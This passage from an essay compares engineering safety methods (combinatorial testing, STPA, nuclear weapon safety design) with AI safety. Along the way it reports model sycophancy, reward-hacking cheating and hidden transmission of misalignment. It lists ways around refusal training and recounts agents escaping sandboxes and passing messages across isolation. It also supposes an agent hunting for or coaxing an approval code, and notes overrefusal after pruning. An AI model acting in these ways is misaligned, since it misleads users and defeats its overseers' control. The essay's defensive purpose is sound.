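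Changes that pass tests separately can fail together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 3 points more than a flattering one, and two new changes each give the flattering answer 2 points more. The honest answer still scores 1 point higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 1 point higher with both. Testing the changes separately would not reveal this, but testing the combined model could. OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy.

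| Check before release | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Any specific measure of sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Excessive agreement with ordinary users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model seemed helpful and well behaved | An explicit check for sycophancy |
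| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Whether answers that users liked were also good for them |

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good and the trial users seemed to like it. The trial and the new reward both relied on users' ratings, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. The trial was therefore poor evidence that the reward had done no harm.

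The case is only partly a coupling. OpenAI trained for user approval and got sycophancy as well, but if the main reward had been suppressing sycophancy until then, the update also reactivated it. The evidence is weaker than in the warmth study because OpenAI does not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, and says only that each "may have played a part".

### How literal the comparison with hardware is

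The same weights help to produce different behaviours of a language model, so those behaviours are not separate in the way that hardware parts linked by parasitic coupling are. Sharing weights also lets a model apply what it learns from one question to others, so it is not a defect in itself. The closest hardware equivalent is probably a shared power supply, which designers include on purpose but which can also carry disturbances between circuits.

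For emergent misalignment, the comparison is more than a metaphor in one respect, because Nadaf found an internal pattern that researchers can measure, block and add. The coupling in Hahm and colleagues' models is harder to locate. They tried steering a model with the pattern for the trained trait, and the linked trait appeared. If the patterns for the two traits simply overlapped, removing the overlap should have prevented this. With *v* as the pattern for the trained trait and *u* as the one for the linked trait, they used:

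v′ = v − (v·u / u·u) u

For example, if *v* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the corrected pattern *v′* is (0, 4), which has no component in the direction of *u*. The linked trait still appeared in 60% to 80% of answers at the most effective settings, although each setting was tried on only ten questions. The link between the traits is more complicated than an overlap between those two patterns.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned model can make another model misaligned through number sequences. The researchers trained a model on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and had it write the sequences. They removed every sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. Someone who inspected the remaining sequences would see no sign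 of this influence, just as stray capacitance does not appear on a circuit's drawings.

The comparison remains an analogy in the cases of warmth and the GPT-4o update, because neither account identifies a path inside the model. In the GPT-4o case, the changes may have interacted simply because training added their effects into one score.

Engineers can often estimate a hardware coupling before they build the circuit, using the distance between two conductors and the signals they carry. Nothing as precise exists for language models, but some internal measurements have predicted side effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a set of questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona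 feature indicated misalignment before it appeared in the model's answers.

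## Testing for interactions nobody has thought of

Measurements inside a model can predict some side effects of a change, but engineers mostly find unwanted interactions by testing whole systems. A system of 100 components has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 3.9 million sets of four. Nobody can test every combination, so testing is worthwhile only if a small share of them reveals most of the faults.

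### How many conditions a failure needs

There is evidence that this is often true. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each recorded failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "high" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing scientific data and compared the counts with earlier ones for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server.

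The table gives the share of failures that needed at most a given number of conditions to occur. The figures come from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide also has data on network security software.

| Software | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
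| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |

No failure needed more than six conditions. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a real medical device that failed under two, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow rate below 2.2 litres a minute. The 2004 paper counts only one condition in the loss of Ariane 501, a horizontal speed higher than Ariane 4's. By the same method, the Boeing 777 upset near Perth needed about three: an accelerometer that failed with a high reading, a power cycle and the failure of a second accelerometer.

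Failures that needed at most two conditions made up a larger share of the total in the medical devices than in the browser, the server or the NASA database. One might expect the reverse, because the devices were already on the market and testing should have removed their simple faults, while the other three systems were still in development.

The evidence is limited because only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail for a count, and because the records include only failures that somebody noticed. A fault that needs eight conditions at once could stay in a product for years without causing a failure. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly addresses the second limitation. It reports that in several studies, tests of every combination of four to six factors detected all the faults that exhaustive testing had found. But exhaustive testing is possible only when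 there are few combinations, so those studies may not represent large systems.

### Covering every pair

A *covering array* is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings at least once. Some arrays do the same for any three or more settings. Suppose a chatbot has three on-off settings: web search, memory of earlier conversations, and a compressed version of the model. The settings can be combined in eight ways, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of values.

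| Test | Search | Memory | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. The tests would therefore expose a fault that occurs whenever search and compression are both on, but would miss one that occurs only when all three settings are on.

The saving grows with the number of settings, because each test covers one combination of every pair. A tester can cover all the pairs among 100 on-off settings by numbering the settings from 0 to 99 and writing each number in binary, with seven digits. In the first test, only the settings whose first digit is 1 are on. The next six tests do the same for the other digits, and another seven repeat these tests with every switch reversed. Any two settings have different numbers, so they differ in at least one digit. The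 test for that digit has one of them on and the other off, and the reversed test has the opposite. Two more tests, one with everything on and one with everything off, cover the remaining combinations. That makes 16 tests for all 4,950 pairs, and the same method needs only 22 for 1,000 settings.

Larger combinations cost more. For *n* settings with *v* values each, the number of tests needed to cover every set of *t* settings is proportional to:

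vᵗ log n

Going from pairs to sets of three therefore multiplies the number of tests by roughly *v*. In the 2010 guide, 13 tests cover every set of three among ten on-off settings, which have 1,024 combinations in all. For 20 inputs with ten values each, the 2004 paper estimates that covering every set of four could take 20,000 tests. That is a lot of work by hand, but a computer can generate and run the tests.

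### What a covering array leaves out

The main limitation of a covering array is that it combines only the factors somebody has listed. An engineer testing the power press could cover every combination of guard, controller and motor settings and still miss the air jet that shakes the guard switch closed. In Rushby's unanticipated interactions, the component that causes the trouble is often missing from the analysis. Someone testing Knight Capital's router would have had to list "old code still installed" as a possible condition of a server.

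Testers also have to choose which values to test. Flow rate, for example, can vary continuously, so they divide it into a few ranges and test one value from each. They would miss the medical device's fault if they put 2 and 3 litres a minute in the same range and tested only 3.

How testers divide up the factors also determines what the tests cover. *M³-Test* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about pictures, describes two options: treating the altered picture as a single factor, or splitting it into the kind of alteration and its strength. If there are five kinds and four strengths for pictures, and the same for questions, then treating the 20 altered pictures and 20 altered questions as two factors requires 400 tests to cover every pair. Splitting them into four factors could reduce this to about 25 tests, but these would no longer include every picture with every question.

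The order of events matters too, but an ordinary covering array ignores it. On the 777, the power cycle did harm because it came after the first accelerometer failed and before the second did. Running a list of events forwards and then backwards covers both orders of every pair, but only two of the six possible orders of any three. NIST has a separate tool for generating sequences that cover more orders.

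*TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing relies on the assumption that most failures need only a few factors. This assumption is less certain for neural networks. The counts above came from conventional programs, in which most decisions depend on one or two variables. A language model's answer can depend on hundreds of words together, so those counts are weak evidence about how many conditions must combine to make it fail.

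Finally, the tester must know what the correct result is. A crash is easy to recognize, but a wrong answer may not be, and a language model used as a judge may share the tested model's mistakes.

### Making parts fail on purpose

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cause a failure to check whether the system copes with it. On the power press, a technician could bridge one guard switch with a wire, open the guard and try to start a stroke. The second switch should keep the slide up, and the controls should show that something is wrong. The technician must then remember to remove the wire.

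A useful set of tests makes each part stop, respond late and respond wrongly, since different kinds of failure can expose different flaws. Stopping one of AWS's three Enactors would probably have caused no trouble, because the other two could do its work, but slowing one down for long enough could have exposed the flaw that caused the outage. Disconnecting an accelerometer on the 777 would likewise have been a poor test of what happens when it gives a high reading.

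The manufacturer of the 777's reference unit used fault injection to test its corrected software. The method also suits error-handling code, which rarely runs in normal operation.

Engineers can also test a service by disrupting it while customers are using it. This reveals problems that a small test copy may not have, such as the queue of expired leases that kept AWS's servers from starting after its database recovered. The test can also cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. Engineers can limit the damage by starting with a small share of customers and deciding in advance at what measurements they will stop.

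Covering arrays save less work when engineers test combinations of failures, because a test in which half the parts fail will usually stop the system and reveal nothing about particular pairs. Injecting each pair of failures among 100 components separately takes 4,950 tests, or about five weeks of continuous running at ten minutes per test.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Fault injection would not have been an obvious way to find the Mars Polar Lander's problem, because no part failed. *Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), the hazard analysis based on Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control, starts from commands instead. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe four steps:

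1. Define the losses to prevent and the *hazards*, conditions of the whole system that could lead to them. Each hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what gives commands to each part and what feedback comes back.
3. Look for *unsafe control actions*. For each command, ask whether harm could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
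4. Work out *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) classifies a command to disable the lander's thrusters while it is still in the air as the unsafe control action, and the false landing signal from its legs as part of the loss scenario.

The same steps work for an *AI agent*, a language model that can use tools and act without approval for each step. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. It can list and change events and send emails. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent reveals the appointment in an email to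 a colleague.

The first step identifies two losses: the exposure of the user's private information and colleagues not learning in time that a meeting has moved. In the control structure, the user instructs the agent, the agent commands the three tools, and the list of events returns to the agent as feedback. The third step can examine the command to send an email.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example for the calendar agent |
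|---|---|
| Not given | It moves a meeting without telling the attendees |
| Given when it should not be | It sends private details to a colleague |
| Wrong time or order | It announces the new time before changing the calendar, and the change then fails |
| Stopped too soon | It emails two of five attendees and stops |

In one loss scenario for the second row, the tool returns full details of every event, nothing marks the appointment as private, and the model includes it in the email as a helpful reason for the change. Each tool works correctly. The user approves the new time but never sees the email.

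This gives engineers a test they might not have thought of. They can put private appointments of several kinds in the calendar, create conflicts, and inspect every email the agent sends. They also need to check that attendees still hear about the change, because an agent that sends no emails would pass a test for privacy alone.

Doshi and colleagues also built a simplified mathematical model of the agent and its tools, and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a certain length. The program quickly found leaks when the agent was unrestricted. It found none after they added rules on where private data could go, and harmless sequences still worked. The result depends on private data being labeled correctly, and they had not yet built the system that would enforce the rules.

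### What STPA has found in AI systems

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They considered three controllers: the safety team, the software engineers and the agent. One unsafe control action was the safety team shutting down the agent too late. This can happen without anyone making a wrong decision, because the warning may wait in a queue or the approval may take too long. The published material they worked from mentions a 30-minute monitoring delay, during which an agent taking one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions.

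They also used a method that looks for trouble in the normal variation of everyday work. It helped them see that when a company upgrades its model, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitors are still set up for the previous model. Testing the new model and the monitors separately could miss this mismatch.

These problems are hypothetical. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical company from public documents, did not estimate probabilities, and accept that other analysts would produce a different list. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published safety argument for an AI system and concluded that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

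Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest some scenarios, but the models are another system that can go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools. It lists hazards such as a request to the model that leaves no record and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors.

Some evidence supports the claim that STPA finds more hazards than fault trees, but much of it comes from people who developed the method. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many others, at much lower cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) cites a comparison in which STPA revealed hazards that a standard aviation safety process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, people and operations. Carlucci and colleagues rejected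 fault trees in advance as unsuitable, so they did not compare the two methods. A longer list of hazards is not necessarily better. It would help to know how many of the extra hazards later occurred or led engineers to change a design.

### Testing an AI model after every change

Developers should test the exact version that people will use, including its system prompt, tools and compression. Four-bit compression can bring back knowledge that seemed to have been removed from a model, so results from the uncompressed model do not carry over to the compressed one. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents, warns that an agent can behave very differently when it runs on another language model. It combines five measures of test coverage by multiplying them and taking the fifth root. If four measures are 100% and the fifth is zero because nobody has tested any of the intended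 models, an ordinary average would be 80%, but this method gives zero.

A covering array can reduce the number of versions that need testing. Suppose a company offers three levels of compression, two system prompts, two sets of tools, memory on or off, and three fine-tuned variants. That makes 72 versions. In Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's guide, ten tests cover every pair of settings in a system of this shape. Because a model's behaviour varies from one answer to the next, each test needs many prompts. At 300 prompts each, ten versions require 3,000 answers, compared with 21,600 for all 72.

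Developers should also repeat their tests after every change, however unrelated it seems. Training on mathematics and coding partly brought back cheating in one of the models that He and colleagues studied. The tests need to cover more than what the change was meant to affect. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before it released a GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic.

A third rule is to fine-tune copies of the model in several ways before release and measure each copy again. The two retraining tests by He and colleagues provide a pattern for this. In the test that used unrelated reasoning problems, they also saved the model at several points and tested each saved version. A developer could add the kinds of training that customers are likely to do, such as teaching a friendlier style or a specialist subject. An untouched model given the same training would serve as a comparison.

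Finally, developers should keep a test for every behaviour they have suppressed. The WebKit flaw returned even though its old test still passed, because that test used only one route to the flaw. Tests for a model should therefore try several routes to the same behaviour. In the cheating experiment, the hints were a claim by an expert, a piece of grading code, hidden data about the question, and a note that looked like a system message. A model could learn to ignore the expert's claim and still follow the grading code. Developers should also keep the test questions out of the training data, or the model may learn to pass the test without losing the behaviour.

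A developer with 200 suppressed behaviours and 300 prompts for each would need 60,000 answers for every version. If each behaviour's test gave a false alarm one time in 20, about ten of the 200 would give one even when nothing had changed, and somebody would have to repeat them with new prompts. A sensible compromise is to run a small set of tests after every change and the full set before release, with more prompts for behaviours that could do serious harm. Fine-tuning many copies of a large model is more expensive, so developers might try most directions on a smaller model first. That could mislead them, since the same training affected cheating differently in He and colleagues' two models.

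### Links that only the right change reveals

A more basic objection is that these tests may never include the change that matters. The links that Hahm and colleagues created between traits stayed mostly hidden unless the researchers trained the model on exactly the right trait. If only one of 1,000 possible kinds of training revealed a dangerous link, a developer who tried 20 at random would have a 2% chance of finding it.

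The odds may be somewhat better than that, because training on a similar trait can produce some of the linked behaviour. Of the six similar traits that Hahm and colleagues tried, three produced at least a little of it and the other three produced none. Training on a love of eagles instead of owls produced it in 9% of answers, and an interest in chemistry instead of quantum physics in 10%. A developer who saw such a result could explore similar kinds of training. But the researchers already knew which traits were close to the right one.

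Instructions alone also brought out the linked traits in these models, so prompts could be used for the search instead of fine-tuning. A developer could try thousands of prompts with the compute needed to fine-tune a few copies. Nobody has shown that this works for links that arise in ordinary training, and the developer would still need to recognize the second behaviour as a problem.

Developers can avoid part of the search by testing a model after each change. If a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the developer can test the finished model before the customer uses it, so it does not have to guess which training will reveal a link. The tests detect only the behaviours they cover. This approach does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the people who fine-tune it may never test it or tell the developer what they did.

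## Designing so that a dangerous state is hard to reach

No test program covers every accident or later change, so designers also try to build systems that stay safe in situations nobody has imagined. The engineers responsible for American nuclear weapons have probably taken this approach furthest. A weapon must work when the president orders its use and must never explode otherwise, even in a fire or an aircraft crash, over decades of storage and transport.

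### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Each could have exploded with the force of about four million tons of TNT. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), an officer had told President Eisenhower in 1958 that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation of such weapons "approaches zero".

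Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a 1987 review from Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of the complete weapon. One bomb's parachute opened, and the review gives this sequence for it:

1. A pin kept the bomb's generator switched off. The crew could pull it out from the cockpit with a cord, but the aircraft twisted as it broke up, and this pulled the pin.
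2. The bomb fell out of the aircraft, which pulled a cable and started the generator.
3. Switches that sense air pressure operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.
5. The crew had left the ready/safe switch on "safe", so the bomb did not detonate.

Once the pin was out, the pressure switches, timer and crush switch worked as they would have in an attack. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, points out that a bomb goes through essentially the same conditions whether a crew drops it on purpose or by accident. The devices were separate, but all depended on the same assumption, that a bomb falls only when somebody releases it.

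The remaining switch was a weak defence. It turned when it received 28 volts from the aircraft, and Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that loose wires or a short circuit could supply the same voltage in a crash. A crew member could also bump the control or play with it out of boredom. Wellerstein quotes an internal film in which Sandia engineers mention some 30 incidents where these switches had operated by mistake.

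The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. According to the National Security Archive, the impact turned the indicator on its ready/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts the bomb needed to detonate. The 1987 review says this bomb's conventional explosive went off, but the Defense Department's account, which Donnell quotes, says there was no explosion.

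### Barriers, signals and weak parts

The broken contacts helped by luck, but Sandia's engineers later designed weapons in which a vital part would reliably break. They first had to give up earlier designers' assumptions that soldered joints would come apart in an accident and that a short circuit to ground would leave the bomb a dud. In the late 1960s, a new safety group tested these assumptions and found that burning circuit boards made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact could force switches closed. The group kept the damaged parts in a "burned board room" to show to managers and visiting officials.

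Listing possible accidents did not work either. In 1964, a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, writes that the designers had not anticipated this combination of cold and heat. The engineers therefore adopted three principles that should work in accidents nobody has described:

- *Isolation* means keeping energy away from the parts needed for a detonation. Barriers enclose these parts completely and block electrical energy from outside.
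- *Incompatibility* means that the weapon responds only to a signal that accidents are very unlikely to produce. A switch called a *strong link* blocks the way through the barrier until it receives a particular pattern of pulses. According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, the engineer Robert Peurifoy had proposed such a signal to replace the plain 28 volts.
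- *Inoperability* means that a vital part fails before the barriers do. This part, the *weak link*, may contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barriers and strong links give way.

The weapon does not store the pattern for the strong link until the crew arms it, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. If the pattern has 20 pulses, each of which can be one of two kinds, there are 1,048,576 possible patterns, so a random one would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching on its only attempt. Electricity in an accident isn't truly random, so designers would also have to avoid patterns that a loose, sparking contact might produce.

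The weak link protects against long fires, which eventually destroy any barrier. If *t*<sub>w</sub> is the time at which the weak link fails and *t*<sub>b</sub> the time at which the first barrier fails, the weapon stays safe as long as:

*t*<sub>w</sub> < *t*<sub>b</sub>

Wolfgang compares this to a race between an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock to see which melts first. Engineers need to predict only which part will fail first, not how hot the fire will be or how long it will last. An uneven fire is harder to allow for, because it may heat a barrier before it heats the weak link.

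The same ideas would work on a power press. The guard could send the clutch a coded signal that a frayed wire could not produce. If the clutch needed compressed air, a plastic air hose could be the weak link, because a fire would melt it and leave the press unable to close.

### Targets that tests cannot confirm

In March 1968, Carl Walske, a Defense Department official, set limits on the probability that a nuclear weapon would detonate accidentally before receiving the first signal to arm.

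| Conditions | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire | 1 in a million for each accident |

The second limit assumes that an accident has already happened, so designers cannot meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. The National Security Archive describes the standard as a yearly risk for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons, but Walske's letter, which Wolfgang quotes, sets the limits for each weapon and each accident.

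Engineers would need to put about 3 million weapons through accidents without a detonation to support the second limit with 95% confidence, according to the rule for failure-free tests. Wolfgang calls such probabilities almost impossible to verify, because the tests would use far more parts than anyone would ever make for the weapons. Donnell adds that no number of destructive tests would be enough, because so many kinds of accident are possible.

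Designers instead combine several safety subsystems, each of which may fail one time in 1,000. Two independent subsystems would both fail one time in a million. But as with the two guard switches on the press, even a small share of common-cause failures would put the real figure far above the limit. Weaver accepts that the multiplication is valid only if the subsystems are independent, and that independence is harder to achieve in a more complex weapon. Fire is an obvious shared cause because it can soften two strong links at once. The weak link is there to deal with fire, but it would not help against a design mistake that affected every subsystem.

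The limits are therefore more useful as design goals than as measured risks. In the mid-1970s, a review of the existing weapons could not determine how unsafe they were. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials chose gradual improvements, partly because no weapon had detonated by accident. In 1990, only half of the American stockpile had the new safety design.

Safer designs also had drawbacks. Every extra switch is another part that can stop a weapon from working when its owners want it to, and the Army resisted adding one in the late 1950s for this reason. Stevens describes a later study of a bomb whose conventional explosive would not go off in a crash. The bomb would have been several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, which the Air Force would probably have disliked.

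### Deleting instead of disabling

For many of the earliest American nuclear bombs, crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use. This was stronger protection than any switch, because a bomb without its capsule could burn or explode but a nuclear detonation was physically impossible. From the late 1950s, manufacturers sealed the material inside, and designers had to rely on disabling the weapon instead.

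Giving up separate capsules had practical advantages, because they were hard to keep track of, exposed workers to more radiation, and could not be inserted into a missile's warhead in flight. Deleting a dangerous function is generally safer than disabling it, but the owner then has to manage without it. Knight Capital could easily have managed without its old trading code, which it no longer used.

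Developers have three main ways to keep a language model from giving dangerous answers, and these differ in how close they come to deletion.

| Method | What developers do | Closest equivalent in a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Leave dangerous material out of the training data | Leaving out the capsule |
| Pruning | Set the weights that help produce harmful answers to zero | Cutting the wires to a part that is still there |
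| Refusal training | Train the model to decline harmful requests | Setting the ready/safe switch to "safe" |

Of these approaches, refusal training leaves the most of the hazard in place. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists several easy ways around it. An attacker can fine-tune the model on a handful of examples, write the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue, or just change how the model selects its words.

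Orgad and colleagues tried pruning instead. They collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model and gave every weight a score:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

Here *W* is the weight, and *L* is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the harmful answer a lower probability. The last term is the rate at which *L* changes as *W* changes. If *W* is 0.5 and this rate is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by roughly 0.1, which means the weight helps produce the harmful answer. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks.

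The researchers needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Harmful answers became much less common, even when they also disabled the model's ability to refuse, though the model then often wrote incoherent text. Removing weights identified from requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so the different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend on some of the same weights.

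But pruning did not delete the dangerous knowledge. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. When the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge by pruning, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities.

Pruning can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, removing about 3% of a model's weights, thousands of times the share that Orgad and colleagues removed. For Mistral-7B, unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.17%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and its general usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13. One existing alternative eliminated unsafe answers but refused every harmless request in the test.

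Filtering the training data comes closest to deletion, because a model cannot memorize text it was not trained on. But the developer must choose what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training, and filtering out a text also removes any useful knowledge in it. Filters can also miss number sequences like those that passed misalignment from one model to another, or a link between traits that no single document contains.

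A model trained on filtered data may still get the missing material from a web search, a user or later fine-tuning. But an attacker would have to supply the knowledge itself, whereas a few examples can be enough to restore the harmful answers of a model that has been pruned or trained to refuse. Filtering should therefore work best for specialized knowledge, such as how to make a particular weapon. It is less promising for behaviour such as insults or flattery, which a model can learn from almost any large collection of text.

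### Checking that the barriers hold

Sandia's burned circuit boards showed that engineers have to test isolation under the conditions in which they will rely on it. Donnell notes that every barrier lets some energy through, so designers also need to know how much leakage the parts inside can tolerate.

AI developers test agents in *sandboxes*, computing environments that are supposed to be cut off from other systems. In two cases, the separation that developers expected did not exist. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages.

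OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the incident made the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. OpenAI has since reported stronger isolation for its most advanced research.

To check isolation, a developer could put a unique string of characters in one agent's workspace, then search the other workspaces and all outgoing traffic for it. A better test would be to ask a capable agent to get the string out, since it may try routes that its developers haven't considered. If the agent fails, that shows only that the routes it tried did not work. Programs on the same processor can also leak information through its cache, so the most dangerous tests may need separate machines.

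These measures cost money and make the agents less useful. An agent without internet access cannot look up documentation or install software, so developers will be tempted to make a small exception for each task.

### Keeping signals and interfaces simple

A strong link is easy to analyse because it accepts only one pattern. Programmers can get part of this benefit by keeping a program's input format simple. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can check its inputs as thoroughly, but developers can still simplify the connection between the model and its tools.

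The calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment could write any text in an email. If the email tool had accepted only a meeting's identification number and a new time, and had added standard wording itself, the agent could not have mentioned the appointment. It also could not have apologized for the short notice or answered a colleague's question.

For more dangerous actions, such as deleting a customer's database, the tool could require a code that a person enters on a separate device. Storing the code in a file that the agent can read would be like storing the unique signal in the bomb. Unlike a fire or plane crash, an agent might search for the code or persuade somebody to enter it, so the code must be secret as well as unusual. Requiring a person's approval causes delays, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

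### Stating assumptions in a safety case

Proofs about computer programs failed when their models of the processor left out speculative execution. The proofs would have been more useful to engineers if each had included a list of assumptions and a way to check those assumptions in service, as OSHA requires for the brakes on some power presses. Engineers can also try to shorten the list. Sandia National Laboratories defines assured safety partly as requiring the fewest specific assumptions about the environment in an accident.

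For each nuclear weapon, designers write a document explaining how its safety features meet the requirements, and independent assessors review the design. In other industries, engineers write a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. Developers could also write a safety case for training an AI model, since the model may learn to use tools and cause harm before they release it. OpenAI argues that confidence in safety should increasingly determine how fast AI progresses, and a safety case would let others examine the grounds for that confidence.

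A safety case for a training run might include these claims:

| Claim | Assumption | Evidence that the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot affect outside systems | The sandbox has no way out | A planted string appears in outgoing traffic |
| Monitors will notice harmful behaviour | They still work on the latest version of the model | They miss harmful examples that staff add as a test |
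| Staff can stop the run before it does serious harm | The harm develops more slowly than staff respond | A practice shutdown takes longer than planned |

A developer would look for this evidence throughout the run and pause if it appeared. A case that is correct on the first day may be wrong a month later, because training changes the model.

Writing and checking such a case takes time, and the company that writes it has an interest in a favourable conclusion. Outside reviewers can help if they see the evidence and have the authority to delay the run. An argument for safety may also contain a mistake nobody has noticed, as Ord and colleagues describe. A written record helps later engineers too. According to Weaver, new weapon designs stopped in the early 1990s, and when work resumed in the mid-2000s, engineers had to track down the reasons for their predecessors' choices.

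### Making safe states easy to enter

A strong link that receives the wrong signal locks itself without an operator having to decide whether the signal was dangerous. OpenAI has adopted a similar default for its internal systems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a process that triggers a security alert unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The process is therefore shut down if the investigation takes longer, but a fast agent can do a lot of harm in half an hour.

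Developers could also build something like a weak link by giving an agent access to its tools for five minutes at a time and letting only the monitoring system renew that access. If the monitoring system crashed, the agent would lose access within five minutes, even if nobody noticed the crash. But temporary access can make recovery harder, as AWS found when too many leases expired at once during its outage.

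Stopping is also not always safe, as the shutdown of Ariane 5's guidance units showed. A developer can usually pause a training run and continue later from a saved copy of the model, losing some computing time. But an agent that stops halfway through changing a company's records may leave them worse than before, so it needs a way to finish or undo the change.

### When the dangerous ability is also the useful one

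A nuclear weapon has one especially dangerous function, which its owners hardly ever want to use, so designers can lock it without interfering with anything else. People value general-purpose language models because they can help with almost any task, but the same ability may be useful in one task and dangerous in another. For example, someone who wants to repair a flaw in a program may ask a model the same questions as someone who wants to exploit it.

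Pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues partly answer this objection. Pruning reduced harmful answers with only a limited loss of ordinary abilities, which would be impossible if the two always depended on the same weights. The separation was clearer in models trained to refuse harmful requests. However, the pruned models refused more harmless questions about finance, and their largest losses were in following instructions. A model can probably lose much of its willingness to help with obvious harm without losing its general usefulness, but it may still do worse on legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.

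Developers can also restrict a model's surroundings instead of its abilities. A calendar agent does not need a tool for running programs, so its developer can leave that tool out even if the underlying model is very good at programming. The same restriction would make a coding agent nearly useless, because it has to run programs to test them.
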